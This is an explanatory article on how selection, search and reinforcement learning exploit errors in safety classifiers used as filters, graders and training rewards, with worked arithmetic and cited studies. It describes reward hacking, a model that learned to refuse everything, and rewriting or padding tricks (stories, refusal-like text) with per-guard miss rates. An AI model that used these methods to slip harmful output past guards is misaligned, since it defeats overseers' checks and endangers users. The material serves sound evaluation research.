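# Optimization pressure against safety classifiers used as graders or rewards

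## Safety classifiers as filters, graders and rewards

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe under a written content policy. Companies that offer chatbots use guard models to block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers also count the labels to grade how safe a chatbot is, and developers use them as a reward in training, so that the chatbot becomes more likely to write text that the guard model labels safe.

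A guard used as a grader or reward acts as a judge, meaning any model whose verdict serves as a measurement. The judge's scores often determine which texts are kept. Optimization pressure is selection, search or training that favours outputs because a judge scores them well. It can fill the pool of outputs with texts that the judge gets wrong. A guard that errs on one text in twenty in a published test may err far more often on texts that a search or training run has produced to score well.

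### What goes in and what comes out

Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, shows the usual design. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it by further training a 7-billion-parameter language model on labelled conversations. Its input consists of a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, a second line listing the violated categories. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under "criminal planning".

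Behind the word sits a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word of the output can serve as a score. Google's guard family works much the same way: *ShieldGemma* (2024) puts one written rule at a time to the model, asks whether the text violates it, and compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers. With the settings that the ShieldGemma team used in its tests, the score is

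p(violation) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

and the highest score across all the rules becomes the overall score.

Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the text counts as unsafe. One configuration of *PGuard* (2026), a guard for text and images, uses thresholds for user prompts that range from 10% in some risk categories to 87% in others. A verdict of "unsafe" therefore depends on the developer's tolerance for different errors as well as on the content of the text.

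Some guards report more than whether a text is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that also labels whether the chatbot refused. The paper gives the example of "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label alone cannot distinguish them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on the content policy in force.

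Newer guards also accept a content policy that the developer writes at the time of use. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small open model that works this way, as does OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Traditional classifiers, as OpenAI describes them, never receive the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

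### One verdict, three uses

Suppose a guard gives the tiger reply a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and the developer has set the threshold at 0.5.

A guard used as a filter blocks unsafe replies. According to *GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the system usually answers an unsafe prompt with an automatic refusal, while an unsafe reply makes the chatbot generate a new one, which the guard also checks. Rao and colleagues found that adding WildGuard to a chat interface as a filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 79.8% to 2.4%.

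In an evaluation, the same verdict adds one to a count. If the guard flags 6 of 200 replies, the chatbot's unsafe rate is 3%. Developers publish comparisons of models based on these rates, and the differences are sometimes very small. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists a change of 0.10 percentage points from the previous model on its automated text safety test. Staff reviewed the flagged material by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. A few mistaken verdicts can account for a difference that small.

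In training, the classifier's verdict is used as a reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the probability of harm from one, which gives the tiger reply a reward of 0.1. A polite refusal with a 0.02 probability of harm would earn 0.98. The paper also tests a thresholded version, in which the tiger reply would earn 0 and the refusal 1. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also uses a continuous reward, computed from the guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".

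### Counting the errors

Take 100 chatbot replies, of which human raters consider 20 harmful, and an invented guard with these results:

| | Guard labels it unsafe | Guard labels it safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 4 harmful replies that the guard passed are false negatives, or misses. The 8 harmless replies that it flagged are false positives, or false alarms. ("Positive" always means "judged harmful" here, however odd that sounds.)

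Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Papers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 73% here. Plain accuracy is 88%, which makes the guard look better largely because many of the replies are harmless and easy to classify.

The base rate, the share of harmful texts among all those judged, is 20% in this table. Precision depends heavily on the base rate and is hard to interpret without it. If the same guard judged 1,000 replies of which only 20 were harmful, with the same error rates, it would catch 16 of the 20 but also flag 98 of the 980 harmless replies, and its precision would fall to 14%.

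### Three forms of pressure

The mildest form of optimization pressure is selection among samples. In best-of-N, a model writes N candidates and somebody keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Nothing steers the candidates toward high scores, so selection can only find outputs that the model already produces occasionally. With enough samples, it can still find many of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges in attack research, covers a best-of-N attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per harmful request. An ordinary filter also applies a little of this pressure when the chatbot rewrites a blocked reply, since the user receives the first version that the guard happens to pass.

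Guided search uses each score to choose the next attempt. A program alters a prompt, reads the judge's score for the resulting answer, and continues from the alterations that raised the score. The search can reach outputs that random sampling would practically never produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels the two cases "implicit" and "explicit" judge hacking, and stresses that the attacks' designers did not set out to exploit the judge in either case.

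Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In the main runs of Lee and colleagues, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 32 prompts at each of 300 steps, for a total of 76,800 scored answers per run. Each answer's reward counted relative to the others for the same prompt. If seven answers earn 0.90 and the eighth earns 0.98 because the guard failed to detect something in it, the update favours whatever set the eighth apart. This change also carries over to new prompts, unlike a single sample that happens to score well.

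Such training can carry a model far from where it began. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the trained model for moving away from it. In its simplest form, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers from the trained model, dividing each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. If every sampled answer is ten times as probable under the trained model, the estimate is about 2.3.

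The coefficient β sets how heavily the penalty weighs divergence. Lee and colleagues used 0.001 in their main setting. In the simple formula above, a divergence of 2.3 would then lower the reward by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a weak constraint. The penalty also depends only on distance, so it penalizes a move toward texts that the guard wrongly passes no more than an equally large move toward harmless ones.

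The order from selection to reinforcement learning is a rough ranking by optimization pressure. Selecting from ten thousand samples may well apply more pressure than a short training run with a heavy KL penalty.

### Two directions of pressure

Which errors come to matter depends on the verdict that earns the reward.

A chatbot in training is rewarded for "safe" verdicts. It may get more reward by becoming harmless, which is the intended result, or by refusing nearly everything, as a Qwen model did in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* when the guard's verdict was its only reward. It may also write harmful text that the guard misses. In the table above, training moves replies into the "safe" column, and the reward is the same in both rows. People who try to get a harmful request past a filter also push text toward the "safe" column.

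An automated red-team search, which attacks a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, optimizes in the opposite direction, toward answers the judge labels unsafe. Each answer it counts as a success may be harmful, or it may be a harmless one that set off a false alarm, like the 8 in the table. Researchers summarize such searches by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to have drawn out a harmful answer, and false alarms inflate it. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which rests on 6,642 human-verified labels, concludes that many attacks owe part of their reported success to such judge errors.

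The same guard can make a trained model look safer than it is and an attacked model look weaker than it is. Recall matters most for the training run and precision for the red-team search, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show either.

Some judges also make far more errors in one direction than the other. Lee and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability, on WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test set that accompanies WildGuard. Counting only verdicts in which Jev had at least 93% confidence, it passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and flagged no harmless ones. These results seem to make Jev better suited to scoring red-teaming than to providing a training reward, since a model in training could learn to produce the kinds of harmful responses that Jev passes. A fixed test set cannot show whether a model would learn to do so.

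### Human labels and rival content policies

Developers nonetheless normally validate guards on fixed test sets. They collect texts, have people label them, and measure how often the guard agrees with the labels. Inan and colleagues had Meta's in-house red team label 13,997 prompts and responses, and held back a quarter for testing. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues had three people label each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs and used the majority label.

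The human labels are also unreliable. WildGuardTest annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on whether a response was harmful, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.72 on the much simpler question of whether a response was a refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its own guard's mistakes to human labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong.

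Developers also disagree on what a guard should flag. Llama Guard's original list has six categories of unsafe content. Qwen3Guard's has nine, including copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. A reply that reproduces a whole chapter of a recent novel could therefore violate Qwen3Guard's policy but fit none of Llama Guard's original categories. Li and colleagues gathered 19 such lists, containing 167 separate rules, to train their own guard.

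The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much this matters by running many guards on the same benchmarks. Two of these are Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, and OpenAIMod, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, which has more permissive ones. The Qwen Team scored its own guard in a strict mode, where "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in a loose mode, where it counts as safe. The F1 scores were:

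| Guard | Aegis | OpenAIMod |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard beats ShieldGemma by 19 points on Aegis, where it fits the labels well, and loses by 10 on OpenAIMod, where it flags too much. The Qwen3Guard rows are more informative because they come from the same weights and differ only in how the middle label is treated. That difference moves the score by 12 to 15 points.

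The report's headline average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B across seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. With a single mode used throughout, the guard averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of its rival PolyGuard. The report discloses this choice, but a developer who has to pick a mode before knowing the labels should expect about 86.

This makes it harder to show that a model has learned to fool its guard. When a second guard flags answers that the first one passed, the first may have missed real harm, or the two may enforce different content policies. Telling these apart requires human readers who work from one written content policy, and with agreement as low as 0.50, even they will be unable to resolve some cases.

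## Theory: why accuracy figures fail under optimization

An accuracy figure is an average over a particular collection of texts. Selection, search and training change that collection, and an unchanged guard can have a very different accuracy on the new texts. The general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

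Simple arithmetic shows the mechanism behind the adage and puts numbers on it. A hypothetical guard misses 2% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 12% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 93%.

### Base rates

If h is the base rate, then

precision = 0.98h / (0.98h + 0.12(1 − h)).

If a classifier flags 98% of harmful texts and 12% of harmless ones, its precision is 89% when half the texts are harmful, but about 8% when 1% are. People who assemble benchmarks seek out harmful texts because a test set with only a few cannot measure how often the classifier misses them. A well-behaved chatbot writes very few harmful texts, so precision on the benchmark can greatly overstate precision in use.

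Evaluations that count flags have the same problem. The share of flagged replies is 0.12 + 0.86h, where h is the share of replies that are harmful, so a chatbot that never writes anything harmful still scores 12%. A chatbot that halves its harmful output from 1.2% to 0.6% lowers the count only from 13.0% to 12.5%. An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve for h, but only if the 2% miss rate and the 12% false-alarm rate hold for the texts under evaluation. If the false-alarm rate on the new chatbot's replies is 13% instead of 12%, the count rises to 13.5% even though harmful output has halved.

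### Repeated tries

Repeated attempts make at least one error more likely. Suppose a red-team program samples ten answers to a request and records a success if the guard flags any of them. If all ten are harmless and the guard wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 12%, the chance of no alarm is 0.88^10, or 28%, so the program records a false success 72% of the time. If the guard also misses each harmful text with an independent probability of 2%, someone with 100 drafts of a harmful text gets at least one past it with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

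Independence is a strong assumption here, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for programs that check mathematical answers. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model, the correlation between checking errors within a group was 0.53. The standard survey formula for clustered data turns that into an effective sample size:

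8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7.

Eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. As Xin points out, part of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others. This doesn't change the chance of at least one error, because the errors are concentrated on certain prompts either way.

Applying the same correlation to a safety guard shows how much it can change these figures, though a real guard's correlation may differ. Suppose each prompt has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with the right average and a correlation of 0.53. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless samples then drops from 72% to about 29%, and the chance of at least one miss in 100 harmful drafts drops from 87% to about 9%. The guard catches all 100 drafts for most prompts but misses one quickly for a few.

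Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the success rate after k attempts followed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The average over prompts usually rose far more slowly, because a small group of prompts had a tiny p. −log(average success) fell roughly as k^(−b), where the exponent b depends on how many prompts have a p close to zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average. An error rate measured on one sample per prompt therefore does not determine the success rate after 10,000 attempts. Human rechecks of best-of-N attacks can show how many of the recorded successes were false alarms.

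An honest chatbot that redrafts until its guard approves is also making repeated tries. However many it makes, its final text is a random draw from the texts that the guard approves. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts cannot lower the share of wrong programs among those that pass, so that share caps the method's accuracy at any budget. In the simplest case, training a chatbot on a guard's verdicts also makes its output a random draw from the texts that the guard approves.

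### Training on the verdict

Suppose the starting model answers some set of prompts harmfully 40% of the time. The guard divides its output as follows:

| | Guard approves | Guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8% | 39.2% |
| Harmless | 52.8% | 7.2% |

Write p(y) for the probability that the starting model produces text y, and let v(y) be 1 if the guard approves y and 0 if it flags it. Training looks for a new distribution q that maximizes

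average of v under q − β × KL(q ‖ p).

To find the best q, define a reweighted version of the starting distribution,

p_β(y) = p(y) × e^(v(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p_β).

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best q is p_β.

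With a pass/fail verdict, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every approved text by e^(1/β) and that of every flagged text by 1, before Z rescales the total. The guard approves 53.6% of the starting model's output. At the optimum it approves 76% when β is 1, about 90% when β is 0.5, and 99.996% when β is 0.1. As the penalty weakens toward zero, the probability of flagged texts falls to zero and approved texts keep their original proportions to one another, so the limit is the starting distribution conditioned on approval.

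*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the convergence and shows that this distribution is the closest to the starting model among all those with full approval. Its divergence from the starting model is −log(approval rate), here 0.62, which is small enough that a developer monitoring the divergence would see no sign of trouble.

At this limit 0.8 / 53.6, or 1.5%, of the trained model's outputs are harmful, down from 40%, so by ordinary standards the training worked. But the guard can no longer detect the harm that remains. The only harmful outputs left are ones it passes, so it flags none of them and its recall is zero. Its accuracy has still risen from 92% to 98.5%, because nearly all the outputs are now harmless and it approves them. Training has also removed the harmless answers that the guard used to flag, which made up 7.2% of the original output.

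### A second reward

Developers seldom reward safety alone, because a model can satisfy a guard by refusing everything. They add a second reward s(y), typically for helpfulness. The optimum then weights each text by p(y) × e^((v(y) + s(y))/β), so approved texts no longer keep the proportions they had under p.

On harmful requests, the harmless answer is often a refusal, and a helpfulness score may well be higher for the answer that does what the user asked. Suppose the second reward multiplies the weight of the missed harmful outputs by 20 relative to the harmless approved ones. Their weight grows from 0.8 to 16, against 52.8 for the harmless outputs, so the harmful share becomes 23%. With a factor of 100 it becomes 60%, and in both cases the guard still approves practically everything.

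A small difference in helpfulness can produce such factors. A lead of δ in the second reward multiplies the odds by e^(δ/β), so a lead of 3β multiplies them by about 20. That lead is 0.3 when β is 0.1. With the β of 0.001 that Lee and colleagues used in their main setting, it is 0.003, if training reached the optimum.

The table below shows how the optimum changes as the penalty weakens. It assumes that every harmful answer, caught or missed, earns 0.3 more of the second reward than a harmless one.

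| β | Factor favouring harmful answers | Guard flags | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 46% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 29% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 16% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.05% | 23% |
| 0.065 | 100 | below 0.001% | 60% |

The guard's count and the true harm fall together as β decreases to about 0.2, so a developer has good reason to trust the count. Below that value, the true harm rises while the count keeps falling, even though the guard makes the same errors on the same texts throughout. Researchers can compare these predictions with a study of detoxified language models and with the Qwen Team's training runs against Qwen3Guard.

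### Random errors and consistent ones

The calculation assumes that the guard stays fixed, that training reaches the optimum, and that the starting model already produces some of the texts the guard misses. The source of the 2% matters because of the last assumption. If it comes from a benchmark full of texts the starting model would almost never write, conditioning on approval leaves those texts almost as rare as before.

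The calculation also assumes that if the guard misses a harmful text once, it will pass that text every time. Suppose instead that its errors were random, so that at each judgement it had a 2% chance of passing any harmful text and an 88% chance of passing any harmless one. A harmful text would then earn 0.02 on average and a harmless one 0.88, and with a weak enough penalty, training on the verdict would eliminate harm altogether. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors like these. In its model, the direction of learning depends on the sign of the difference between the approval rates for good and bad answers, which is 0.86 in this example. As long as the difference is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. The paper's experiments on Python problems, with artificially flipped verdicts, reproduced the predicted reversal when the difference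 crosses zero.

So the same 2% miss rate is compatible with a final harm rate of zero, 1.5% or 60%. Real guards are closer to the consistent case, because a guard is a fixed set of weights that gives the same text much the same score each time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly by training two language models on sums of decimal numbers and planting errors in the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors and consistent rejections of correct answers in a certain format only delayed training, but consistent approvals of wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the correct one, the share of wrong answers it approved rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, the outcome depended on the word. A polite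 opening word left most of the arithmetic intact, but the name of a programming language led the model to write imitation program runs with made-up results, and its true score fell to nearly zero.

The initial error rate did not predict any of this. In one comparison, training collapsed when errors fell on one side of the correct answer but only stalled when they fell on both sides, even though the two-sided errors were a strictly larger set. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the emphasis on wrong approvals, using a setup in which the true reward is known exactly. It reports that one checker biased toward approval lowered true reward in every replication run, and that models exploited a second such checker even more.

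Training may also fail to reach the ideal optimum because one set of weights serves every prompt. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this effect with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate was always the same. Only the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, and conditioning on approval would have left that share unchanged. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on the other 63. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, with wide variation between runs.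 At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

This suggests that a guard's failure to flag one unusual text matters less than its failure to flag a style of harmful writing on most topics. The same experiment compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy.

Dymetman describes another departure, which arises because a language model can easily put nearly all its probability on one approved text but can't easily spread it over all approved texts in their original proportions. In a toy example with 27 possible sequences, nine of them valid, a limited model with β at 0.1 put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. If a chatbot collapses like this, its one remaining answer to a given prompt is either harmful or harmless, and the 1.5% figure doesn't predict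 which.

### The limits of the training log

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot detect the guard's misses from within the training run when the guard is the only source of feedback. Two worlds could have the same guard, prompts and starting model but differ in whether any approved texts are harmful. The reward depends only on the guard's approval, so training would produce the same texts, scores and updates with the same probabilities in both worlds. A monitor that reads only the training log therefore cannot distinguish them, however detailed the log is. By the same argument, no adjustment based on the log alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee less harm without also suppressing good answers.

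Moya and colleagues also derive when the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows. Call this share q, and let g, w and r be the directions in the space of model weights that most increase the log-probability of good accepted answers, wrong accepted answers and rejected answers. The share grows exactly when

(w − g) · (g − r) + q × ‖w − g‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so wrong answers help reinforce themselves. The first term is positive when the traits that distinguish good answers from rejected ones are even stronger in wrong accepted answers. For example, if harmless replies tend to be calmer in tone than flagged ones, and missed harmful replies are calmer still, each step toward calmer prose increases missed harmful replies faster than harmless ones.

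The growth condition assumes a checker that never rejects a good answer, but the hypothetical guard rejects 12% of them. The argument about the log does not seem to need that assumption, since the log depends only on the verdicts.

Information from outside the guard, such as human review, can reveal that it is approving harmful outputs. If 1.5% of approved outputs are harmful, a person who reads 200 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. If 23% are harmful, reading 12 gives about the same chance.

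### Low test error and high regret

How accurate must a guard be before it is safe to optimize against? Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) answer this question for learned rewards in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure the outcome of training by its regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best attainable behaviour, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). When a reward model has low test error but optimizing it produces high regret, they call this an error-regret mismatch.

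They begin with a guarantee. If the test data give every possible case some probability, then for any tolerated regret L there is a level of test error low enough to ensure regret below L. Lukas Fluri's summary of the work on the forum LessWrong gives the sufficient condition, which amounts to

test error < c × (probability of the rarest case) × L,

where c depends on the task and is never more than 0.71. The probability of the rarest case makes the guarantee nearly useless for language. Among all possible chatbot answers, the rarest has a probability so close to zero that no finite test could establish the required accuracy. The bound is also tight to within a factor of about 1.4, so a cleverer proof would not rescue it.

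For a fixed test error, a reward model can pass the test and still make a bad behaviour optimal if that behaviour produces only outputs whose total probability in the test data is below the error. One such model matches the true reward everywhere except on those rare outputs, which it gives the highest score.

Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose developers reward it for refusing dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, such as different languages, and at least one style will hardly occur in the training data. A reward model can score that style completely wrongly while adding almost nothing to its measured error, and a chatbot trained to maximize the score may learn to use it. With enough styles, changing the test data doesn't help. If there are 50 styles that do not overlap, at least one makes up no more than 2% of any test set, and a reward model could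 be wrong about all of it with a measured error of no more than 2%.

This worst-case result proves that a bad reward model with low test error exists, but it does not show how often ordinary training would produce one. Fluri acknowledges this limit and adds that deep learning usually does better than the worst case.

Fluri and colleagues extend the result to training with a KL penalty, but this extension applies only partly to a pass/fail guard. Their construction can give rare texts scores high enough to overcome the penalty, whereas a pass/fail guard can give nothing higher than a pass. If the verdict is the only reward and training reaches the penalized optimum, the harmful share of approved outputs stays where it started, at about 1.5% (0.8% / 53.6%) in the example. The harmful share of all outputs falls toward that figure as the penalty weakens. In this case, a low miss rate on the starting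 model's own outputs does provide some guarantee. Without any penalty, the guarantee disappears because every distribution over approved texts earns the same reward, including one that consists entirely of misses.

### Overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues published the classic study of how true quality typically changes during optimization, as opposed to in the worst case. They studied reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer and express the prediction as a score. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language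 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The constant a describes the early gain and b the damage that accumulates later. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, which means four times the divergence, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then checked it successfully at up to 60,000.

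Larger proxies had a smaller b and therefore withstood more optimization. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the run early, although the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure across methods.

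Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curves with a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the true score rises less than the proxy, but it never falls if the noise is well behaved. The inherited 1.5% resembles this case because the true harm is higher than the guard's count but does not grow under further pressure. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in the true score mainly to the extremal case, in which optimization moves the outputs outside the range where the proxy learned its rule. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length when the answers are already far too long.

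The classification also includes a causal case, where the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, and an adversarial case, where the model manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues did not think the models of 2022 were capable of such manipulation, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were.

One relationship remained unclear in 2022, namely how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply it. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K the permitted divergence, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

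√(min(log M, K)).

The formula follows from treating the possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. A divergence of K lets a model pick roughly the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The lower of these two limits determines the gain.

The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one allows optimization toward differences that the proxy cannot measure. If a budget matches the data, doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, √(log M) grows by a factor of only 1.4.

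The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In the noise-free test with the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data are strong evidence of very slow growth but weaker evidence for the formula's exact form. The experiments covered best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, but not training a model's weights or collecting human preference judgments.

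### From preference scores to verdicts

These curves come from scores with no natural upper limit, whereas a yes/no guard gives no additional reward for improving a text it already approves. After approval, the reward does not push the model toward ever stranger outputs, as it does in the extremal case. If the verdict is the only reward and the model reaches the optimum, harm falls steadily from 40% to 1.5% as the penalty weakens, without the later decline in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. That decline appeared in the table above only because a second reward ranked the approved texts. Drift from shared weights could also cause it.

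The data law applies more loosely to guards, because they usually learn from labelled examples instead of comparisons and predict whether harm is present, not how good an answer is. A finite set of labels should still support only a limited amount of selection, but these experiments don't test the exact form of that limit for guards.

Many guards used as rewards give a continuous score rather than a yes/no signal. When the reward is one minus the guard's probability of harm, approved texts receive different rewards depending on the guard's confidence, which acts as the second reward. If harmless replies get a harm probability of 0.02 and the missed harmful ones get 0.01, then with β at 0.001 the difference multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by about 22,000, and more than 99% of the outputs at the optimum would be harmful. If the missed replies instead get 0.40, still below a threshold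 of 0.5, the same reward virtually eliminates them. With a continuous reward, the misses to worry about are therefore the confident ones, such as the 30 harmful responses that Jev passed in the test by Lee and colleagues.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many training systems round their rewards to 0 or 1 to reduce this kind of exploitation. Rounding stops harmful texts that the guard confidently rates as safe from earning more than harmless replies, but it also gives full reward to every harmful text that the guard only just lets through.

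## Tests that change the wording and keep the harm

A guard is most dangerous as a reward when it consistently misses one kind of harmful text. Researchers can look for such misses without training a model. They take responses that people have labelled harmful, change the style, framing or encoding while keeping the harmful content, and run the guard again. The correct verdict is still "unsafe", so every verdict that flips to "safe" is a new miss.

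Studies count these flips in different ways. A flip rate usually covers only the harmful texts that the judge caught before the wording changed, while a miss rate covers all the harmful texts. If a judge catches 2 of 100 harmful texts before the change and none afterward, its flip rate is 100%, but its miss rate has risen only from 98% to 100%.

The tests also need controls. People have to relabel the altered texts, because a rewrite may remove some of the harm. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) adds two more controls. The first is a neutral edit, such as a change in spacing, which shows how much editing alone changes the verdicts. The second is repeated runs on identical input, since a chat model may answer differently each time.

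### Restyled answers and added text

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four dedicated classifiers, meaning models trained specifically to label harm: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the classifier that came with HarmBench, a public benchmark for attacks on chatbots. They sampled 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from a set of 300, of which a majority of three annotators had labelled 110 harmful. Each harmful response in the sample therefore counts for two percentage points of the miss rate.

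The first test used a language model to rewrite every response as a list, as formal news or as a story, with instructions to keep the information. The second left the original responses unchanged and added long, harmless passages that read like refusals, either after the response or on both sides of it.

| Judge | False alarms, unaltered | Misses, unaltered | Misses, news style | Misses, story style | Misses, text added after | Misses, text added on both sides |
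|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 24% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 50% | 52% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

The largest effect of style alone was on the HarmBench classifier, which missed 6 of the 50 harmful texts in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Rewriting them as lists made almost no difference to any judge. New human labels for the rewritten texts agreed with the old ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had not turned harmful texts into harmless ones. It may still have made some of them less useful to a wrongdoer, which a yes/no label would not show. In the paper's example, a list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a brooding narrative.

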